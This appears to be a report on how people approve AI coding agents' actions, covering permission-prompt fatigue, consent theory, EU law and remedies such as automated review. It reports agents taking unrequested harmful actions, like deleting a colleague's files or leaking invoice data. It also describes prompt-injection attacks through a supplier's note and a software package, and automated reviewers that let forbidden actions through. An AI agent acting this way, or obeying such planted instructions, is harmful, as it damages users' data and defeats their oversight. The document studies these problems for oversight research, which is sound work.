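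The study's data on real sessions suggest that the problem extends beyond paid testers. Among manually approved sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Because the systems picked out suspicious sessions, the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. The figure also leaves out sessions in which the user refused the harmful action, so it doesn't measure how often users catch these actions.

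### Why people reject plans but approve commands

An agent can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

People may object to plans more often because more plans have something wrong with them, so the difference does not by itself show that people examine plans 13 times as carefully. But they could hardly object to two plans in five without reading many of them, which means their scrutiny is selective. General tiredness or unconditional trust in the agent would not explain that selectivity.

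Habituation could explain why users check plans more closely than permission prompts, because plans are longer, less frequent and look different. Users could also be deliberately choosing to check the plan and leave the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who wants a different feature or a simpler design has an obvious reason to reject a plan, but this checks whether the agent understood the task, not whether the plan is dangerous.

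*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that the 17 developers it studied spent a lot of effort drafting plans with their agents but rarely watched the agents work. Several assumed that a good plan would lead to good work, and one said of reviewing the results, "I just look at the plan". The paper calls such shortcuts a form of bounded rationality and considers them necessary because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Most of these developers worked for one technology company and gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they may have had less need to watch than other users do.

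Checking an agent's plan protects users only to the extent that the agent follows the plan and the risks are visible in it. A sensible plan to tidy up a project can still lead to a command that deletes the wrong folder. The permission prompt for that command would be the user's last chance to stop it, but people almost always approve such prompts.

Similarly, developers who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. One might read every line of a new program but barely glance at the request to install it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

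### What developers say about their own checking

Developers report both trust and habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests and oversight.

| What respondents said about themselves | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
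| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Watch the agent less closely after it has performed reliably | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The 31.8% who step back after reliable performance are describing something like earned trust. Those who look more closely at risky requests are partly describing it too, since a sensible reviewer would save effort on harmless ones. The 33.6% who have become less careful could have any of several reasons.

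One of the developers interviewed had at least two reasons for checking less. At first this developer worried about permissions, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". The developer also said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times. Other interviewees talked about time. One complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of a fast tool, and another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, did not plan to read any of it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may therefore reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than a settled preference.

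These accounts probably make people sound more careful than they are, because people who have stopped noticing prompts can't easily report it. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, and three-quarters said they look harder at risky ones, but only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups did different things in different settings, so the figures are not directly comparable.

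In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. If developers relaxed because they believed agents were safe, those who knew of problems should have been more careful. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

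That result is hard to explain if users check less because they believe agents are safe. It does not establish habituation either, because people who give agents more ambitious work may run into more problems and have less time to check. The comparison group had only 46 people, and all the answers were self-reported.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more of their requests without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. This fits the trust explanation, since a person who trusts an agent would be expected to give it more freedom and check it less. But it also means that the agents with the most freedom may get the least scrutiny.

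Developers were somewhat selective about risk. For example, 21% often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services. But for six of the seven types of action, developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers did. One would expect the opposite if people were matching their scrutiny to the possible harm.

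### Trust that turns into inattention

Habituation can also follow trust. A user checks an agent's work, finds it good and reasonably decides to check less. They then see fewer of its mistakes and have less reason to start checking again. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described the change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another described a similar lapse that didn't begin with a decision, saying that when very busy they might not even realise they had stopped thinking about the output.

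Users' trust in an agent is earned only if they would have found out when it failed. Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people notice such failures by having 36 people do programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a hidden defect that passed the available checks. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some of those who missed a defect had made only general checks that could not have revealed it, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

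A user who misses a hidden defect will probably count the task as a success. After ten such tasks, the user may trust the agent more and check the eleventh less carefully. Missed defects also weaken the calculation about 3,000 harmless requests, which assumed that the user would notice any harm. If users notice only half of the harmful outcomes, they need about 6,000 apparently harmless requests to be as confident.

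Visible failures can make users more careful again. One interviewee became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist, and said that the failure "snapped me out of it". Trust and habituation both predict this, because a failure gives users a reason to trust the agent less and is also new enough to get their attention. A user who trusts the agent less should stay careful until it has built up a new track record, but one who was only startled should become less careful again after a few more routine prompts. The interviews did not establish how long the extra care lasted.

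## When an approval counts as consent

A developer who approves a command without reading it has let the agent run it, but may not have consented to it. The same is true of someone who approves without reading when their dot asks to send a shop a bank statement as proof of purchase. Tapping "Approve" counts as consent only if the owner knew what the dot would send and to whom, understood roughly what might follow, was free to refuse, and agreed to this disclosure rather than to disclosures in general. The owner should also be able to stop the dot from doing it again. These five conditions (information, understanding, voluntariness, a specific object and the power to withdraw) come partly from medical ethics and partly from data protection law.

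### Authorising an action and satisfying a rule

Faden and Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), distinguish two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a doctor to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. In the second, consent is anything that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form.

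Autonomous consent and legally effective consent can each exist without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, aged 19, who agrees after long discussions to give a kidney to her injured twin. Her decision is autonomous, but it is not legally effective consent because her state requires people to be 21 to consent to surgery. Conversely, a North Carolina statute they cite made a signed form valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

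Clicking "Approve" always satisfies an agent's condition for proceeding. Whether it is also an autonomous authorisation depends on what the user understood and intended, which a record of clicks does not show. Even a very fast click can be a genuine authorisation. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician having a familiar procedure may need no explanation to give informed consent, and a developer may likewise recognise a safe command in half a second. Their standard requires substantial rather than complete understanding, so people can meet it.

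Faden and Beauchamp suggest comparing sets of consent rules by the mistakes they produce. Other things being equal, better rules lead to a larger number of autonomous authorisations, reject fewer of them on technicalities, and accept fewer approvals that are not autonomous. If a developer approves 200 prompts but takes in only ten, a rule that treats every click as consent may wrongly accept as many as 190. A company might defend such a rule as cheap and convenient, and Faden and Beauchamp allow practical burdens to count, but they put the burden of proof on whoever defends a rule that departs from autonomous authorisation.

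### What the five views imply for an approval

If users hand over control because they prefer to, as the revealed preference view holds, their approvals may well count as consent, provided they knew what they were agreeing to. But wanting something is different from permitting it. A man who would be delighted to find that his neighbour had mowed his lawn has not yet given the neighbour permission to enter his garden. People also consent to things they dislike, such as having a tooth pulled. Evidence that users are happy with what agents do therefore can't replace asking them.

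If concern guides behaviour, approval counts as consent for some people and some decisions. The same user might read an agent's plan and validly consent to it, then approve a dangerous command an hour later without reading it. But concern is only weakly linked to caution, so a company can't assume that its worried customers are protecting themselves.

Habituated users may approve requests without paying attention to them. According to Faden and Beauchamp, people who authorise something must understand that they are taking on responsibility and letting someone else proceed, and must intend to do so. A habituated user may intend only to make the box go away. A clear description of the action and an easy way to refuse don't help a user who has noticed neither. An unread approval can still count as consent if an earlier decision covers it. A user who has deliberately decided to accept every request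 to rename a file can click through the fortieth without reading it, but that decision does not cover a similar-looking request to delete a folder.

Bounded rationality puts understanding in doubt less often than one might expect, because people can understand a choice and still make it badly. The Pittsburgh shoppers knew what both gift cards did, so those who kept the card that tracked their purchases consented to the tracking, even if many would have kept the other card had they started with it. But a user who turns on auto-approve believing that a 0.1% risk stays negligible over thousands of actions has misunderstood what they are agreeing to. Present bias is a harder case, because the user may know the risk but care too little about it at that moment. Treating every impulsive decision as invalid would rule out many ordinary purchases.

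Someone who approves out of resignation may not be doing so voluntarily. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who submits to a doctor's order to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, and neither has authorised anything. A shopper who accepts tracking because they believe the shop will get their information anyway is in a similar position, if they are right. If refusing would have worked, the shopper had a real choice but did not know it, so the missing condition is understanding. Refusing a permission prompt normally works, so resignation is a weaker reason to doubt a user's approval of one, unless the user's employer expects the agent to keep running.

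### Critics who think digital consent is mostly fictional

In 2013 Solove criticised what he called privacy self-management, in which the law gives people choices about their data and relies on them to protect themselves. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he goes further and argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. Companies in the United States often post a notice and treat anyone who does not opt out as having agreed. The EU requires active agreement, which he considers better but still unworkable, because thousands of organisations may each make several requests.

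Solove thinks more information would not solve the problem. His example is a shopper who gets 10% off for letting an online retailer track her on its website. She can't foresee everything she will look at there, or what an algorithm will infer by combining her data with other people's. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years, and he says he does not know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. Longer explanations also take longer to read. The average privacy notice had 2,514 words in a 2008 study, and those of the 20 most-used apps averaged 3,964 words in 2018. Solove concludes that the more the law relies on consent, the less reliable consent becomes.

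Solove limits his argument to privacy, and it applies only partly to agents. Nobody can say what a data broker will infer in five years, but a request to delete a folder can specify which one. Users' ignorance of what they are agreeing to is therefore less of an obstacle to consent for many permission prompts than for data collection. The number of requests is at least as great an obstacle as it is for data collection, because a single agent can make 200 a day.

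Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), argue that consent can be defective because it is unwitting, coerced or incapacitated (given by someone unable to consent). They think digital consent is most valid when, among other things, people are rarely asked to choose and the possible harm is vivid. If a request for approval to delete all of someone's holiday photos arrives among dozens of trivial requests, the possible harm is vivid but the person is not rarely asked to choose.

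Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that US law as a whole has come to rely more on consent while doubts about consent have grown. Corren (2023) proposes in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that regulators account for the burden consent places on individuals, as they already do for the burden regulation places on companies. By that measure, a rule requiring a prompt for every action would burden users heavily even though it costs the company very little.

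### Defenders who want to keep or repair it

The main argument for keeping consent is that taking choices away from people is paternalistic. Some people gladly trade their data for discounts or let an app track their location, and a ban would stop them in order to protect others who choose carelessly. Solove accepts this argument, writing that governments would have to micromanage a great deal and would restrict people's autonomy if they decided in advance who could use which data. Autonomy includes some freedom to choose against one's own interest.

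He proposes a compromise he calls murky consent, which gives a company only a weak licence that regulators can set aside. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. Applied to agents, this would mean that a user's approval did not release the company from these duties. Suppose someone lets an agent handle refunds, and it accepts store credit instead of cash because the shop pays the agent's maker a commission. The maker has been disloyal even though the user agreed to let the agent handle refunds.

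Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, agree that present consent mechanisms are an illusion, but they complain that most people in the debate neither commit to a morally defensible theory of consent nor consider plausible ways to make it work better. This is a fair challenge to Solove's murky consent. If an approval is mostly fictional, it is unclear why it should authorize anything, and most of the protection would come from Solove's four duties. His best answer is that the approval still separates people who want the deal from those who refuse it, but this works only if people who don't want the deal notice that they can refuse.

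Another defence looks at the company's conduct rather than the user's state of mind. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) reject the idea that consent to clinical research is valid only as an autonomous authorisation, and propose to judge it as a fair transaction. On such a view, a distracted user's click might be valid if the company described the action honestly and applied no pressure, since a company can no more be expected to read its users' minds than a shop can its customers'. But it is hard to call the transaction fair if the company knows that many users click without reading, as Anthropic has written of its own users.

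### Agreeing in advance not to be asked

A defender could agree that careless clicks are a problem and argue that users should therefore be free to turn off the prompts. A developer who turns on auto-approve makes one deliberate decision instead of 200 careless ones. Medicine has a precedent for this. Faden and Beauchamp write that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make every treatment decision, although they consider this uncommon. They also accept that people can authorise others broadly, within general guidelines, as well as for a single procedure.

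One considered decision about what to allow is probably better consent than approving 200 prompts unread. But that decision has to meet the same conditions as any other consent. If someone clicks "don't ask again" just to get rid of the sixtieth prompt, one careless click covers every later command of the same kind. A user who never changed a default that allows everything has not made a decision.

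The user must also understand the range of actions they are allowing, even if they can't know each one. Most people can picture what "Claim refunds of up to $300 from these two shops" allows, but not what "Run any command" allows, unless the agent is working somewhere where nothing valuable can be lost.

The comparison with medicine is weaker on the question of who receives the authority. Doctors have professional duties to their patients and can lose their licences, and a patient who leaves every decision to a doctor relies on these safeguards. Someone who leaves every decision to an agent relies on the company that made it, whose interests may differ from the user's. The argument would be stronger if the law imposed something like Solove's duty of loyalty on these companies.

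Broad permissions can also cover more than people expect. A US law once required a customer's consent each time a company disclosed which video they had watched. Solove reports that after Netflix lobbied Congress, it allowed a single consent to cover everything a person watches for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran argued that people who share so easily may disclose more than they mean to. The problem may be worse with agents, because their abilities and the accounts they can reach change. A user who turns off approval prompts while an agent is sorting photos may connect a bank account six months later and forget that the old permission now covers it.

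Users can withdraw a permission in time only if they learn that something is going wrong. Those who have asked not to be notified of individual actions may not find out until their money is gone. Advance consent can therefore justify a limited permission that the user chose attentively and can monitor and revoke, but it does little to justify giving an agent unlimited permission indefinitely.

### People who never saw the prompt

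Even a perfectly attentive user can't consent on behalf of everyone an agent affects. In Faden and Beauchamp's account, people who authorise an action use whatever right, power or control they themselves have. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant for a friend's birthday, and the agent sends the restaurant the friend's email about a medical condition to explain a dietary request. The user can let the agent read the inbox, but can't waive the friend's claim to confidentiality.

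An agent may still sometimes handle other people's information without their agreement. Secretaries have long opened letters from people who did not agree to it, and most correspondents would not object to an agent that only sorts messages by date. But something besides the user's consent has to justify the effect on those people, such as their own permission, their reasonable expectations or a legal rule. Likewise, if a developer approves an agent's deletion of a client's records, that approval may affect who pays for the damage, but it does not mean the client consented.

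The objection from paternalism is also weaker when third parties are affected. A rule that stops an agent from forwarding medical details about a user's friend protects the friend, so the user's right to make foolish choices is no argument against it.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. Regulators interpret the definition in the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), under which neither a box the company has ticked in advance nor scrolling down a page counts as consent. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

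The guidelines are strict about free choice. In one example, a photo-editing app won't work unless its users turn on location tracking and accept targeted advertising. Since the app needs neither to edit photos, the users' consent is not free. The board also thinks employees can rarely consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. These rules directly address some of the causes of resignation.

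They do much less about habituation. The board acknowledges that people who face too many requests stop reading them, which it calls click fatigue, but leaves companies to find a solution. A regulator can inspect the wording of a request and the position of the buttons, but can't easily tell whether the person who clicked was paying attention. A click can therefore meet every requirement that is easy to check without being an autonomous authorisation.

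The GDPR's strict definition of consent applies only to personal data, so it doesn't determine whether a tap on "Approve" permits an agent to buy a television. Even for personal data, consent is only one of six legal grounds, and a company that can't obtain it may be able to use another. The definition concerns data relating to the person who consents, so an agent's user can't consent for a friend, and a company that handles the friend's data under the GDPR needs another ground. The board says that asking for consent once can be enough until the purposes change, which leaves room for standing permissions with a stated purpose.

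### The EU's plans for cookie banners

Cookie banners show what happens when a law requires consent very often, and the EU is now trying to reduce their number. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, partly to limit what it called consent fatigue (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Under the proposal, people would have set their preferences once in their browser, and websites would have had to respect them.

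On October 21, 2026, the EU's governments agreed on a negotiating position that drops the browser signal. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes what they want instead:

- Websites would no longer need consent for certain purposes, such as security or counting their own visitors anonymously.
- Where they still need it, users could refuse with one click.
- After a refusal, a website could not ask again for the same purpose for four months. The Commission had proposed six.

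None of this is law. KIberblick reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that nineteen organisations want the browser signal put back. If the changes are adopted, countries would have 24 months to write the cookie rules into national law, so the changes may not reach users until 2029.

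A browser setting that refuses all tracking is the reverse of auto-approve and is easier to defend. Someone who refuses in advance may miss some benefits but exposes nobody to a new risk, so they need to understand much less than someone who agrees in advance. Solove doubts that software can weigh the risks and benefits in each case but concedes that it can easily carry out a decision to refuse everything.

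The same negotiating position would reduce the role of consent in AI by stating explicitly that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's interests and let people object. Protection would then depend less on a person's attention to a prompt and more on the company's judgement and the regulator's enforcement.

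### Permission and the detection of errors

Users who answer a permission prompt are expected to provide both consent and oversight. Consent settles whether the agent may act, while oversight is meant to catch errors before it does. Someone can provide one without the other. The owner of a dot who knowingly accepts the risk of wrong refund claims has authorised the dot but will not catch a claim for the wrong television. A friend who sees the draft claim may spot the mistake without having any right to approve or reject the claim.

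Consent also affects who is responsible. Faden and Beauchamp note that people who authorise an action become at least partly responsible for it. If a company treats a click on an unread prompt as authorisation, it can blame the user for a deleted folder even if the user never considered the deletion. Even valid consent does not reduce the number of folders the agent wrongly deletes.

EU law treats consent and oversight separately. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

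| | Consent under the GDPR | Human oversight under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Allow the use of personal data | Prevent or reduce harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who provides it | The person the data concern | People assigned to oversee the system |
| What they must be able to do | Refuse, and withdraw later | Monitor the system, interpret and override its output, and stop it |

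The oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028. A personal shopping agent or a coding agent will usually fall outside both groups.

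Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Awareness may not be enough, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents were no more careful than the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an overseer who knows about automation bias may still approve cases unread if there are 300 to clear by five o'clock.

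The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch three-quarters. They would catch fewer if seeing the same routine screen had made both less attentive. Neither verifier can consent for the person in the picture, who may not know a camera was there.

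## Ways to keep control without constant approval

Two people may be able to check every face recognition match, but few users would hire someone to double-check 200 agent commands a day. Other remedies give the user fewer decisions, make each decision easier, or hand it to someone or something else.

The right remedy depends on why users approve actions without checking them. Suppose a company rewrites its permission prompts to describe plainly what each action will do. A user who had stopped noticing the old prompts may read the new ones, at least for a while. A resigned user, who thinks their employer won't accept delays, may understand the new prompt and approve the action anyway.

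| Remedy | Could help users who | Does little for users who | Tests with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger decisions | No longer notice prompts | Think refusing is useless | A few small experiments |
| Rules written in advance | Give in when a prompt appears | Can't foresee what the agent will do | One experiment on broad rules, with poor results |
| Friction, breaks and practice | Are tired or out of practice | Are under pressure to approve | Almost none |
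| Automated review | Have stopped checking, for any reason | Have wishes they never stated | Large tests by companies, few by others |
| Collective rules | Can't refuse, or put others at risk | Want different limits from everyone else | No direct tests |

### Fewer and larger decisions

Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands. One remedy is therefore to ask them to approve the plan, and after that only the steps they couldn't undo. AI companies, governments and safety researchers broadly agree that nobody can approve every step of a long task, and would keep human approval for risky, sensitive or irreversible actions. Singapore's guidance on agents also includes unusual behaviour and anything the user has asked to check. Many would relax these requirements for agents that prove reliable.

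Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explains why asking for approval less often could be safer. A program that refers 500 of an agent's actions a day to a human reviewer is safer than one that refers five only if the reviewer stays alert, and each extra request makes that less likely. Turan finds that safety is highest when the program refers some actions but not all.

A filter can miss some dangerous prompts and still be worth having, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a user who sees 200 prompts a day catches 14% of the dangerous ones. If a filter passes on only the 20 that look riskiest, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones, the user needs to catch only 17.5% of the dangerous prompts among those 20 to do as well as before. Catching half of them would stop 40% of all dangerous prompts.

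*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested better-timed checks with 48 people who supervised agents and fixed the agents' mistakes. The researchers placed checks where a mathematical model predicted they would save the most time. Participants finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checks placed by the model. This supports adding checks to agents that rarely ask, but it is little evidence about removing them from agents that ask constantly. The study also measured time rather than how many dangerous actions people caught.

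With fewer prompts, users have more time for each, but each prompt still has to give them the information they need to decide. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

Even a clear description of a single action may not tell the user enough to decide whether to approve it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

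The researchers designed a prompt that repeats the user's original instruction and states what the pending action would do, including where the file's contents came from. They tested it with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. People who saw a plain prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests, while people who saw the new prompt approved 24%. People who saw the same facts as a list of events approved 33%, so most of the improvement came from having the information. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance.

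The new prompt also lowered approval of legitimate requests from 92% to 86% and raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. At 200 requests a day, that is almost two hours of reading, so a prompt like this is practical only if the agent asks much less often. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, so people had little chance to get used to harmless ones. As with warnings that change appearance, the benefit might fade in ordinary use.

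### Rules that users write in advance

If people give in when a prompt appears, they might do better to decide beforehand. Yan's August 2026 experiment compared this approach with two others. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions were unrequested, including reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

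One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer had not already allowed. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Result | Approved every action | AI reviewed actions first | Wrote rules first |
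|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action individually. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rule writers and the AI-reviewed group did not.

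The rules failed mainly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent prompted them, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is harder to explain why this group approved more when asked. The strictest participants may have written "never" rules and so received fewer prompts, which would mean more of the answers came from lenient participants. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group let through more unrequested actions even counting the automatic refusals. Writing rules may also have made people feel protected and therefore less careful, as privacy controls seem to do. The experiment did not test this, and all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

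Some participants also approved actions they had ruled out before the simulated day began, when asked what they would want an agent to do. In 56 cases, someone in the rule-writing group received a prompt about an action they had said "never" to, and in 24 of these they approved it. Present bias would produce such reversals, but people may also have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the action in context.

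Choosing "ask" made sense, because a rule never to send anything would have stopped useful messages as well as unwanted ones. The session took about 11 minutes, nobody's real money or messages were at risk, and Yan's categories were broad. Narrower rules might work better, and Yan suggests that an agent could propose them. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the agent could offer to stop asking about that person but keep asking about new recipients.

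Salerno and colleagues warn that the clicks an agent learns from may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If someone has approved 40 messages without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would make their inattention permanent.

Rules also need reliable enforcement. Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. No system fully met all three of their criteria, which were little work for users, precise rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on an AI's judgement. Yan tested an AI program that sorts an agent's tools into categories so that rules can apply to them. In a simulation of "never" rules, it let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

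### Support for the reviewer

Another approach keeps people in charge of approval and tries to keep them good at it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it and follow it less closely, which makes them worse at noticing mistakes. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: as a machine becomes able to do more, its operator becomes less prepared to take over when it fails.

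AI companies may also use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries over agents that make problems easy to see. Users would then have even less reason to look closely.

The first step has more evidence than the second. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and on people who accept AI suggestions too readily, but much of it concerns people using AI for their own work rather than supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility. Lost skill also can't explain why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, because people don't lose skills that quickly.

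Their proposals include:

- asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- asking them what assumption an important approval rests on
- breaks, and rotation between tasks
- regular work without AI
- planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them
- removing productivity targets that reward quick approval.

Researchers have tested some of these ideas in settings other than agent supervision. Making people think before they see an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, but Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users like such systems less. Their two new proposals for monitoring reviewers are to track whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise and whether an agent's writing style changes as its reviewer tires. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so the combination of these ideas remains untested.

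Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating the people who review agents' code, and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals by one reviewer. They did not test either measure. If habituation is the problem, rotation should help only when reviewers get a break from similar prompts. Moving someone from one agent to another with the same "Approve" button may achieve little.

Planted errors are more promising as a way to detect inattention. A reviewer who catches 14% of errors would miss all five planted errors about 47% of the time, while one who catches 80% would almost never miss all five. A company could therefore identify many inattentive reviewers with a handful of tests. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers might also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at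 spotting real ones.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. This is a good reply for actions that nobody can undo, since users can't safely learn by making those mistakes, but it is weaker for mistakes like a badly formatted report.

### Automated review in place of the user

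Companies have moved fastest towards no longer asking users for routine approval. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that on August 14 auto mode became the default for Claude Code users on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, except for those who had set a different default. Anthropic announced on October 22 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the coding tool Cursor has made a similar change for new users.

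In both products, an AI model checks the agent's actions against the user's request. If the model blocks an action, the agent can try another way or ask the user. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, says the model reviews actions "instead of you".

The argument for automated review is that software, unlike people, doesn't become less attentive with repetition. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. Adding human review would have raised that only to 89.6%, because testers refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Automated review also rarely interrupts users. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks and that only about 7% of chats involve any interruption.

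Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of manually approved ones. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how often the systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, such harm would be slightly more common in auto mode.

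Another test involved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it reads. A firm that Anthropic commissioned made 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

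In August, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his weblog that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He described an attack in which a software package tells the agent to fetch some files before running a test, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes such isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability.

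An independent test published in November had much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 everyday software tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the automated reviewer allows it.

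| Agent | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |

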